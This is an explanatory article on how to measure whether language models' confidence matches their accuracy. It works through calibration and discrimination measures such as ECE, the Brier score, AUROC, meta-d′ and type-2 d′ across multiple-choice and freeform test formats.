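# Measuring Whether Language Models' Confidence Matches Their Accuracy in Multiple-Choice and Freeform Answers

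## What does it mean for a model's confidence to match its accuracy?

Many people now use large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, to answer factual questions. Because the models make mistakes, researchers record how confident a model is in each answer, grade the answers, and compare the two. If the more confident answers are more often correct, a reader can tell which answers to rely on. The measures for this comparison come partly from weather forecasting and partly from psychology, where several were developed for experiments with two possible responses. Tests for language models rarely have just two options. They may list four or ten, vary the number from question to question, or list none.

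*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. The reference answer is Michio Sugeno. In the original test, the model writes the name itself, so the answer is freeform, and a second model grades it. The grader accepts any response that fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. Here, an answer is "correct" if the grader accepts it, and the model is "confident" if it puts a high probability on the name it wrote.

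*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) turns the same question into a multiple-choice item with four options: Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (so spelled in the paper's list), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The model is correct if it picks option 2, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen option being right. That confidence can be high because the model has ruled out the other options, even if it could never have produced the name unaided. A blind guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 10% of the time with ten. If the number of options varies across a dataset, a confidence of 30% is therefore barely above chance on a four-option question but three times chance on a ten-option one.

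A model's confidence can be measured in three ways. Verbalised confidence is a level of confidence that the model writes out as a number or phrase, such as "80%" or "highly likely". Token-probability confidence is computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters, or to the tokens (words and word fragments) of a written answer. Sampling agreement is the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and used the most frequent answer's share as the confidence.

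These figures can differ for the same answer. Earlier comparisons of verbalised and token-probability confidence reached opposite conclusions about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same. Someone who uses a model through a chat window also sees only its text, not its token probabilities. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) conclude that any evaluation should state which signal it tests.

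### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Written out, the condition is

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

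A match between confidence and accuracy is a property of a set of answers. A single answer given with 80% confidence is either right or wrong, so it cannot show whether 80% was the right level of confidence.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the answers that are wrong. Discrimination can also be perfect when calibration is poor. If a model gives 20% confidence to every right answer and 10% to every wrong one, anyone who knew the pattern could sort its answers without error, but 20% is far too low for answers that are always right.

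Real models usually fall between these extremes. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports results for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 77.8% of the time, so discrimination was moderate. The model was also overconfident, with stated confidence above its accuracy. Psychologists call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and have their own measures of it, such as meta-d′, which comes from signal detection theory.

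Calibration differs from accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two extreme cases. A model that always answers incorrectly and reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0%, while one that always answers correctly and reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

### Three measures on one table of answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with either 90% or 40% confidence, and gets 60 right.

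| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence (90%) | 48 | 12 | 60 | 80% |
| Low confidence (40%) | 12 | 28 | 40 | 30% |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table contains 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

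- The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 × 28 = 1,344 pairs.
- The wrong answer has the higher confidence in 12 × 12 = 144 pairs.
- The two tie in the remaining 912 pairs, which count as 456.

AUROC is therefore (1,344 + 456) / 2,400 = 0.75. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. More than a third of the pairs here are ties, as happens when a model uses only a few confidence values.

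Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. It sorts the answers into groups (usually called bins) with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share right in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (group size / number of answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

The high group has a gap of |0.80 − 0.90| = 0.10 and the low group a gap of |0.30 − 0.40| = 0.10, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10. The model is overconfident in both groups, but ECE would be the same if it were underconfident by the same amounts. In real data, confidence values are spread out, so the researcher has to choose where to divide the groups. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe this choice as rarely justified, even though the result depends on it.

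Some papers report a variant of calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used it on 2,500 expert-level questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the early models tested, got 2.7% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89%. The organisers had discarded questions that leading models of the time could answer, which partly explains the low accuracy but not the high confidence.

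The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. It takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was concerned with how to grade weather forecasts. In the table, the sum of the squared differences is

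48 × (0.9 − 1)² + 12 × (0.4 − 1)² + 12 × (0.9 − 0)² + 28 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.48 + 4.32 + 9.72 + 4.48 = 19.

Divided by 100 answers, this gives a Brier score of 0.19. Half of the total comes from the 12 wrong answers with high confidence.

The error is squared so that a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, so the expected penalty is lowest when q = p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, because a model can bring ECE to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence for every answer.

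Other patterns of confidence on the same 60 right and 40 wrong answers show how the measures part company.

| Confidence given | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 40%, as in the first table | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| The same two groups, relabelled 80% and 30% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 60% on every answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 20% on every right answer, 10% on every wrong one | 1 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

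The second and third rows have the same ECE, although the confidences in the third row are no help in choosing between answers. The last row has a perfect AUROC, although its stated numbers would badly mislead anyone who took them literally. Both faults worsen the Brier score, so *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) treats it as a measure of calibration and discrimination together. However, a poor Brier score doesn't show which of the two went wrong.

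Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, since it ignores whether the confidence values match accuracy. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC instead, because verbalised confidence is often on the wrong scale and sampling agreement moves in coarse steps set by the number of samples. The table suggests that poor discrimination is harder to fix than poor calibration. A developer with enough graded answers can learn to read this model's 90% as 80%, which fixes the calibration, but relabelling the two groups would leave the 12 wrong answers in the high-confidence one. Still, good discrimination is of little use to a person who sees one answer marked "90%" and has no graded answers to check it against.

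Confidence that reflected only how hard a question is in general would still separate right from wrong answers fairly well, so a high AUROC does not show that a model can tell what it knows. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing versions of a model saved at different points in its training. It used questions that one version answered correctly and another incorrectly, so that the difficulty of the question could not explain the difference. For the open model Marin 8B on *Jeopardy* quiz questions, confidence from the model's probabilities over candidate answers had an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set and 0.760 on the selected questions. The higher score on the full set was probably due in part to the model recognizing which questions are hard.

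### Test sets for the four formats

Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026) compared models' confidence with their accuracy and with their later willingness to stand by an answer. It covered all four formats, each with its own test set.

| Test set as used | Options per question | Blind guessing | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, rewritten | 4 | 25% | The right option |
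| MMLU-Pro | Mostly 10 | About 10% | The right option |
| SuperGPQA, hard questions | 4 to 10 | 10% to 25%, depending on the question | The right option |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | None | No fixed rate | GPT-4o judges that the answer matches the reference |

The rewritten SimpleQA gives every question three wrong options written by a language model: one similar to the right answer, one dissimilar and one unrelated. In the Rosenblatt example, the unrelated option is Golden Gate, which is not a person. Anyone who notices this has only three options left to choose from, so guesses can be right more than 25% of the time.

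MMLU-Pro (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a harder successor to MMLU, a widely used exam with four options per question. It raised the number of options to ten, mainly to make lucky guesses rarer. Reviewers then removed added options that turned out to be correct, so only 83% of the 12,032 questions have ten. Kumaran drew 500 science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro and describes the format as ten-option.

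*SuperGPQA* (2025) covers 285 graduate disciplines with 26,529 questions and an average of 9.67 options. Kumaran used 500 questions from its hardest tier, and 86% of those had ten options. The number of options therefore varies little in this subset, and a blind guesser would score between 10% and 12%. On option counts alone, the subset looks much like MMLU-Pro as published.

Humanity's Last Exam represents the freeform format, although 24% of its questions are multiple-choice and the rest ask for a short exact answer. Kumaran worked from a text-only subset of 1,451 questions, used 500 of them for the main test, and treated the answers as free text. The exam's reference answers are also open to dispute. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the exam, reports that flawed items bias both accuracy and calibration figures. For example, a wrong reference answer can make a model look overconfident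 when its answer was right.

The four sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so a gap between two of them cannot be put down to format alone.

### Deciding which answers to trust

The most direct use of confidence is in abstention, where the model answers if it is sure enough and otherwise says that it does not know. Wei and colleagues describe a scoring scheme that rewards this, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and a penalty for a wrong one. If the penalty is 5 points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 5/6, or about 83%. The model in the first table would answer its 60 high-confidence questions, since its stated confidence is 90%, and at that accuracy it would score 54 − (6 × 5) = 24 points. But only 80% of those answers are right, so it scores 48 − (12 × 5) = −12, which is worse than the 0 it would get by abstaining on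 all of them.

A model's confidence can affect whether it answers a question or abstains. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues altered activity inside Google's Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with high or low confidence. The model abstained less when they boosted the confidence signal and more when they suppressed it.

Routing applies the same idea to a workflow by accepting some answers automatically and sending the rest to a person or a stronger system. For automated marking of student work, *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) reports the share of marks that a school could automate while keeping accuracy above a target. If the model in the first table marked the work, accepting only its high-confidence marks would automate 60% of the marking at 80% accuracy. With a target of 90%, the school could automate none of it, however high the model's stated confidence.

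People also have to decide which answers to trust, usually with less information than a routing system has. Steyvers and Peters note that models seldom express uncertainty, that readers rely heavily on such expressions when they appear, and that people without expertise in a subject may be swayed by features as superficial as an answer's length. The public reports that accompany new models offer these readers little help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

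## Why do measures built for two-way choices fail with more options?

In psychology experiments, AUROC rises when the task gets easier, even if people become no better at judging their answers. On an easy task, most errors happen in borderline cases, where confidence is low anyway, so confidence separates right from wrong answers more easily. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau devised meta-d′ to correct for this. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, which measures performance on the task itself, gives the M-ratio. Rahnev (2025) describes the M-ratio as the dominant measure in the field in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*. The correction requires a model of how people produce their answers, and the standard model allows for two kinds of item and two possible answers.

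### How meta-d′ works

Signal detection theory describes how an observer sorts uncertain evidence into two categories. Suppose a language model reads 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative sentences and labels each one "positive" or "negative". The theory assumes that each sentence produces a single value of internal evidence, which is higher when the sentence seems more positive. The values for positive sentences form one normal distribution and those for negative sentences another, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "positive" when the value is above a cut-off called the criterion.

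If the model labels a positive sentence "positive", that is a hit. If it gives a negative sentence the same label, that is a false alarm. The distance between the centres of the two distributions is d′, and it follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. If the model labels 841 of the positive sentences and 159 of the negative ones "positive", z is 1 for the hit rate and −1 for the false-alarm rate, so d′ is 2. A model that leans towards "positive" has more hits and also more false alarms. In theory its d′ stays the same, because the leaning moves only the criterion.

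After each label, the model also states high or low confidence. In the theory, confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the criterion, so two more cut-offs, one on each side of the criterion, separate high confidence from low. An ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence it used for the label, with none lost. With a d′ of 2 and confidence cut-offs one standard deviation on either side of the criterion, it would give high confidence to 1,000 of its 1,682 right answers and to about 46 of its 318 wrong ones.

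Now suppose the tested model gives high confidence to 1,000 right answers and 114 wrong ones. Its confidence separates right from wrong less well than a d′ of 2 would allow. To measure the shortfall, a researcher finds the d′ at which an ideal observer with the best-fitting confidence cut-offs would produce these ratings. This value, called meta-d′, is about 1 here. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, or about 0.5.

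Real studies usually have more rating levels, and the fitting program handles the ratings for each response separately. It also keeps the criterion in the same relative position as in the observer's actual answers. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* describes the set-up as an actor who makes the decision and a rater who gives the confidence rating. An M-ratio of 1 means the rater used all the information the actor had. A lower value means some of it went unused, and a value above 1 is possible if more information arrives after the decision.

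The table below shows why the correction matters. It compares an ideal observer on three tasks, ordered from hardest to easiest. The observer's criterion is midway between the two classes, and its confidence can take any value.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 1 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 | 1 |

The observer uses its evidence perfectly every time, yet its AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.90. *HMeta-d*, which presents a program for estimating the M-ratio, also notes that task performance affects AUROC.

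### Three language models on two-way judgements

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, used the method on the kind of task it was designed for. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium, all released in 2025. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative in the sentiment task, and whether it came from speech or writing in the source task. For the missing-word task, the researchers deleted a "the" from half of the sentences, and the models judged whether one was missing. The models received each sentence in a new conversation and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The sentiment task had 20,000 sentences, and the other two had 10,000 each.

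| Task | Model | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
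| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every M-ratio was below 1, so by this measure none of the three models used all of its evidence. GPT-5's M-ratio varied the least, from 0.83 to 0.87.

DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 on the sentiment task to 0.57 on the missing-word task, which is close to no discrimination. Its M-ratio, which includes the correction, hardly changed. The model had much less evidence in the missing-word task, but its confidence reflected about the same share of it. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. AUROC and M-ratio can also rank results differently. Mistral had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on the sentiment task.

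Some of the fall in AUROC may come from coarse confidence ratings rather than from d′. The models used the full confidence scale only in the sentiment task, and in the other tasks Mistral used almost exclusively two of the five ratings. Coarse ratings produce ties, which pull AUROC towards 0.5. For example, GPT-5 had a meta-d′ of 2.00 and an AUROC of 0.73 on the speech-or-writing task, while an ideal observer with the same meta-d′ and finely graded confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.80.

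Within a single task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly gave similar results for the models, which usually had a similar d′. Correcting for d′ matters more when it changes a lot, as it may when the same model takes different tests. AUROC is still useful for some purposes, such as deciding which of a model's answers to trust. DeepSeek's AUROC of 0.57 on the missing-word task means that its confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, however efficiently the model used its evidence.

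Servajean and Servajean also tested whether the models' criterion would shift when the prompt warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5's criterion was −0.13 with no warning, −1.21 with a warning about one answer and 1.00 with a warning about the other. Each warning made GPT-5 less likely to give the answer described as risky. Across all models and tasks, 23 of the 27 comparisons showed no clear change in d′. With two possible answers, then, researchers can usually use the theory to distinguish a change in caution from a change in ability.

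### What changes with more options

To calculate d′ in the usual way, a researcher needs one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. A four-option question doesn't give a single pair of these rates, because if the classes are "the answer is A", "the answer is B" and so on, there are four ways to be right and 12 ways to be wrong. With ten options, there are 90 ways to be wrong. The researcher could compare option A with all the others, then do the same for B, C and D, but this produces four values of d′ and no rule for combining them.

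*A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) concludes that conventional signal detection theory cannot readily handle more than two alternatives. It studies tasks in which a signal may appear in one of several places or not at all. Even with two places, using a separate yes-or-no model for each does not describe the task correctly. The paper instead uses a model with several dimensions of evidence, which estimates both sensitivity and any preference for particular responses from the proportions of each response.

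Language model tests raise a further difficulty because their option letters are not meaningful classes in the way that "positive" is for sentences. Questions whose right answer is option C share only the position where the test's author put the answer. Calculating d′ from the option letters would treat that arbitrary position as a property of the question.

It is still possible to get a d′ from accuracy alone, by making stronger assumptions. Suppose each of the k options produces its own value of evidence, and the model picks the option with the highest. The right option's value comes from a normal distribution centred on d′. Each wrong option's value comes from one centred on 0, and all the values are independent with a standard deviation of 1. If the right option's value is x, the chance that a given wrong option falls below it is Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The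 chance that all k − 1 of them do is Φ(x) to the power k − 1. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx,

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all values of x. The results for two levels of d′ are as follows.

| | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| d′ = 1 | 76% | 55% | 34% |
| d′ = 2 | 92% | 82% | 67% |

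A researcher can also use the table in reverse, to convert an accuracy into a d′. A model that gets 55% on a four-option test and 34% on a ten-option one has a d′ of 1 on both, so its lower score on the second may come entirely from the extra options. If the questions in a test list different numbers of options, the researcher would average the formula over those numbers. The two-option column does not apply to the sentence task, where the ideal observer got 69% at a d′ of 1, compared with 76% in the table. The table's figure is higher because a choice between two listed options supplies two values of evidence, while the sentence task supplies one per decision.

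These assumptions are strong for a language model test. They treat every wrong option as equally likely to be chosen, but in the four-option question about the Rosenblatt Award, a model is much less likely to choose Golden Gate than Kazuo Tanaka. The formula also assumes that the model doesn't favour certain positions in the list.

Even where the assumptions hold, the formula gives d′ but not meta-d′, because accuracy is a single number and can determine only one unknown. To estimate meta-d′, a researcher must also predict how confident an ideal observer would be when it is right and when it is wrong, which requires a rule for turning k values of evidence into one level of confidence. With two options, the obvious rules all rank answers in the same order, so it makes no difference which one the researcher uses, but with three options the rules can produce different rankings.

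### Confidence with three alternatives

Confidence can be measured by the probability of the best option or by that option's lead over the runner-up. If there are only two options and the better one has probability p, its lead is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The lead rises whenever p does, so both measures rank any set of answers in the same order.

An observer faces two questions with three options each. It gives the options probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% on the first question, and 45%, 28% and 27% on the second. The observer should be more confident on the first question under the best-option rule, but more confident on the second under the lead rule, because the lead there is 17 points instead of 1.

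Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, tested which rule people follow. Participants saw three clouds of coloured dots and one black dot, said which cloud the black dot belonged to, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The researchers moved the clouds and the black dot to vary the probabilities of both the best option and the runner-up. When two of the clouds were close together, confidence was lowest around their centres, a pattern that only the lead rule reproduced.

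Li and Ma compared the rules by the Akaike information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit to the data and worsens with extra parameters. The lead rule fit better than the best-option rule by 391 points in the first experiment (13 participants) and by 541 in the second (11 participants). A third rule, based on the overall uncertainty across all three options, fit far worse in both. In a third experiment, also with 11 participants, people learned the right answer after each trial, so they could find out how often they were right. The lead rule still fit better, by 100 points. The margin may have been smaller because more of the dots fell where all the rules predict high confidence.

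Li and Ma suggest that people may be reporting how likely they are to have picked the best available option, rather than how likely they are to be correct. On the first of the two questions above, an observer could be nearly sure that their answer has only a 50% chance of being right, yet quite unsure that it is the best option.

This affects any attempt to build a meta-d′ for k options. If the ideal observer reports the probability of being correct, someone who follows the lead rule will get a low M-ratio. That person may have used all the evidence but reported something other than the probability of being correct. The experiments tested people looking at dots, so they don't show which rule a language model follows. They do show that with three options the measure depends on which rule the researcher assumes, a choice that can be ignored with two.

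### What changes with freeform answers

When a model writes "Michio Sugeno" in reply to an open question, it hasn't rejected any listed alternative. There is no second class of item either, so there are no hits or false alarms. Servajean and Servajean mention the workaround of relabeling each answer "correct" or "incorrect" and applying the method to those labels. They add that this may break the method's assumptions, and that some researchers therefore prefer not to use it outside two-way tasks.

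The problem appears in the 100 answers from the first worked example, where the model gave high confidence to 48 of its 60 right answers and 12 of its 40 wrong ones. If we treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two classes, and high confidence as the response "correct", the hit rate is 48/60, or 0.8, and the false-alarm rate is 12/40, or 0.3, so d′ is about 1.37.

Suppose the questions then get harder and only 30 of the 100 answers are right. The model gives high confidence to 24 of those 30 and to 21 of the 70 wrong ones. The rates are still 0.8 and 0.3, so d′ is still 1.37, although accuracy has halved. In a two-way task, d′ measures how well the observer does the task, which is why dividing meta-d′ by it corrects for difficulty. After the relabelling, d′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is what meta-d′ is meant to measure.

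The M-ratio therefore divides one measure of confidence by another measure of the same confidence. If the confidence values of right and wrong answers form two normal distributions with equal spread, an ideal observer with the d′ already calculated would produce the same ratings, and the M-ratio is 1 apart from sampling error. This holds whether the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well or barely at all. The ratio moves away from 1 when the distributions don't fit this pattern, for instance when confidence varies more among right answers than among wrong ones. A difference between two models' ratios may then reflect only a difference in spread.

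This problem has already undermined at least one published finding. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (July 2026), reports that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked a group of models in exactly opposite orders, and that instruction training slightly lowered the M-ratio of Llama 3, most clearly in science. The survey also relays the advice that applications which depend on confidence should favour models with a high M-ratio.

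The study behind those findings collected 224,000 answers to freeform factual questions from four open models (Mistral, Gemma 2 and two versions of Llama 3) and took confidence from token probabilities. Its later versions replace the M-ratio with an information-based measure, because an open-ended question involves no decision between two alternatives. The new measure puts the four models in the same order as AUROC does, so the two rankings no longer conflict. The ratio of the spread of confidence among wrong answers to the spread among right ones ranges from 0.78 to 1.18 across the models. Differences of this kind would push a relabelled M-ratio away from 1.

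Liu and colleagues published their survey shortly before the revision, so they could not have accounted for it, and the survey still contains the older results. The survey also describes the use of such measures on open answers as unexplored, which seems inconsistent with the M-ratios calculated from freeform questions.

### Can the M-ratio be rescued?

One way to keep the M-ratio is to convert multiple-choice questions into two-way choices. Liu and colleagues describe a method called Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition (DMC), whose developers did this and then divided a measure of how well confidence predicts failure by an estimate of task ability. The resulting ratio is very similar to the M-ratio.

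Keeping the right answer and only one wrong option restores the two-way decision, but the result depends on which wrong option is kept. If the Rosenblatt question offers Sugeno and Golden Gate, almost any model will get it right, whereas offering Sugeno and Kazuo Tanaka tests what the model knows. Blind guessing also rises from 25% to 50%, and the model's confidence now applies to the two-option question. A model might judge well between two names and still misjudge its chances when it sees all four options or none. Showing one candidate answer at a time and asking whether it is right would suit the theory better, since true and false candidates are real classes, but the difficulty would still depend on how the false candidates are written.

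An observer offered two options may also consider other possibilities. *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) models an observer who has more possibilities in mind than the experimenter assumes. In this model, the extra possibilities don't affect the accuracy of the observer's decisions, but they make confidence on right and wrong answers more alike, so the measured efficiency drops. If language models behave similarly, a low ratio on a two-way question could be partly due to unlisted answers that the language model considered.

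The alternative is to extend the measure. The 2013 model of multialternative detection could be a starting point, but it estimates sensitivity and preferences from choices, and a version of meta-d′ would also have to account for confidence ratings. Software is little help so far. *metasignal* (Ranjan, Makwana and Sokratous, 2026) introduces a Python package that computes 17 measures of metacognition but accepts only tasks with exactly two categories of stimulus and response.

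Rahnev also corrects for difficulty, but without fitting meta-d′. He divides the observer's actual AUROC by the AUROC that signal detection theory predicts from the observer's performance. In principle, a researcher could do the same with k options, using the model behind the accuracy formula. But the researcher would still need a rule for confidence to make the prediction, and Li and Ma's results suggest that the choice of rule could change the result.

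The M-ratio's performance on two-way tasks affects whether it is worth extending to more options. Rahnev tested it and 16 other measures on six sets of data from people. The M-ratio largely corrected for task difficulty, as its inventors intended. Between the hardest and easiest conditions, AUROC rose by an average of 2.29 standard deviations, while the M-ratio fell by only 0.18, a slight overcorrection. But people who tended to report high confidence got somewhat higher M-ratios, which shouldn't happen with an unbiased measure. The M-ratio also ranked people inconsistently from day to day, with a test–retest reliability of 0.42 (1 is perfect) at 400 trials per person. This inconsistency may matter less for language models, which researchers can question thousands of times.

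Two of Rahnev's other warnings apply to language model tests. Because the M-ratio divides by d′, it becomes unstable when d′ is near zero, so he advises aiming for a d′ above 1, or about 69% accuracy in a two-way task. Models will often score below that on tests designed to be hard for the best of them. He also recommends using a single level of difficulty, since mixing easy and hard items can inflate the ratio. Most language model tests mix the two, and the sentences in Servajean and Servajean's tasks probably varied in difficulty too. Rahnev found no measure that clearly outperformed the M-ratio, and he still recommends it as a default.

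Rahnev's paper provides little evidence about tasks with more than two choices, because all six of its datasets came from two-choice tasks. He explains that most measures of metacognition apply only to such tasks, and he lists as a limitation that this is true of most of the measures he examined. He is describing how the measures are defined, and he did not test what happens when someone applies them to four or ten options anyway. His wording allows for exceptions such as AUROC, which can be calculated for any answer format because it requires only a confidence level for each answer and a mark of right or wrong.

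## Which measures can be used in every format?

AUROC, ECE, the Brier score, type-2 d′ and mutual information all need only a confidence level and a mark of right or wrong for each answer. They differ in the kind of confidence they need. ECE and the Brier score need probabilities, while AUROC needs only an order from less to more confident. Type-2 d′ needs only a division into high and low, and mutual information works even with unordered labels.

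### Type-2 d′

The d′ calculated from relabelled answers in the last section is a poor basis for an M-ratio, but it is a usable measure of discrimination. Psychologists call it type-2 d′, because judgements about one's own answers are "type 2" and judgements about the question are "type 1". The formula is

type-2 d′ = z(share of right answers with high confidence) − z(share of wrong answers with high confidence).

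For the table of 100 answers, it is z(0.80) − z(0.30), or about 1.37. A value of 0 means no discrimination.

The formula assumes that confidence follows a normal distribution among right answers and another among wrong ones, with equal spread. If the spreads differ, type-2 d′ depends on where the line between high and low confidence falls. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), the study of 224,000 freeform answers described in the last section, found that Mistral's confidence varied more among right answers than among wrong ones. With the spreads it reports, the same confidence scores would produce a type-2 d′ of about 1.3 if the line were set so that 10% of Mistral's wrong answers counted as high confidence, and about 0.7 if it were set so that 90% did.

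*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) uses type-2 d′ instead of meta-d′ for freeform questions. Each model answered a short-answer trivia question from TriviaQA in one conversation and, in a separate one, replied yes or no when asked whether it knew the answer. Because the conversations were separate, the model could not simply endorse an answer it had just given.

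| Model | Accuracy | Raw agreement | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.24% | 84.66% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.68% | 90.71% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.19% | 81.87% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the model's yes or no matched whether it was right. Gemini had the highest raw agreement of the three proprietary models but the lowest type-2 d′. It answered yes on 96% of all questions, including 88% of those it got wrong, and its agreement was high mainly because it was usually right. The two "yes" columns can be calculated from the other figures in the paper.

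If Gemini had always said yes, its raw agreement would have been 92.68%, higher than its actual score. The same is true of the other two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have raised its agreement from 82% to 93%, but its replies would not have helped a user decide which answers to check.

Type-2 d′ avoids this problem, but a yes-or-no reply is a coarse measure of confidence. For some open models, Park and colleagues calculated AUROC from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 had almost the same AUROC, 0.67 and 0.68, but their type-2 d′ was 0.20 and 0.64. The smaller model lost most of its discrimination when its graded confidence was reduced to a yes or no. The near-tie between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also needs some caution, because the two models had very different thresholds for choosing between "yes" and "no".

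### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. Uncertainty here means entropy, in bits. If a share p of answers is right, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit when half the answers are right, and 0 when all or none are. Mutual information is the entropy before anyone looks at the confidence, minus the average entropy that remains afterwards:

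I = h(share right overall) − Σ (share of answers at this confidence level) × h(share right at this level).

In the table of 100 answers, 60% are right, so the starting entropy is 0.971 bits. The high-confidence group is 80% right, with an entropy of 0.722 bits, and the low-confidence group is 30% right, with an entropy of 0.881 bits. The average entropy, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.722 + 0.4 × 0.881 = 0.786 bits, so knowing the confidence lowers the entropy by about 0.185 bits. Dividing this by the starting 0.971 bits gives a normalised mutual information of 0.19, so confidence removes 19% of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right.

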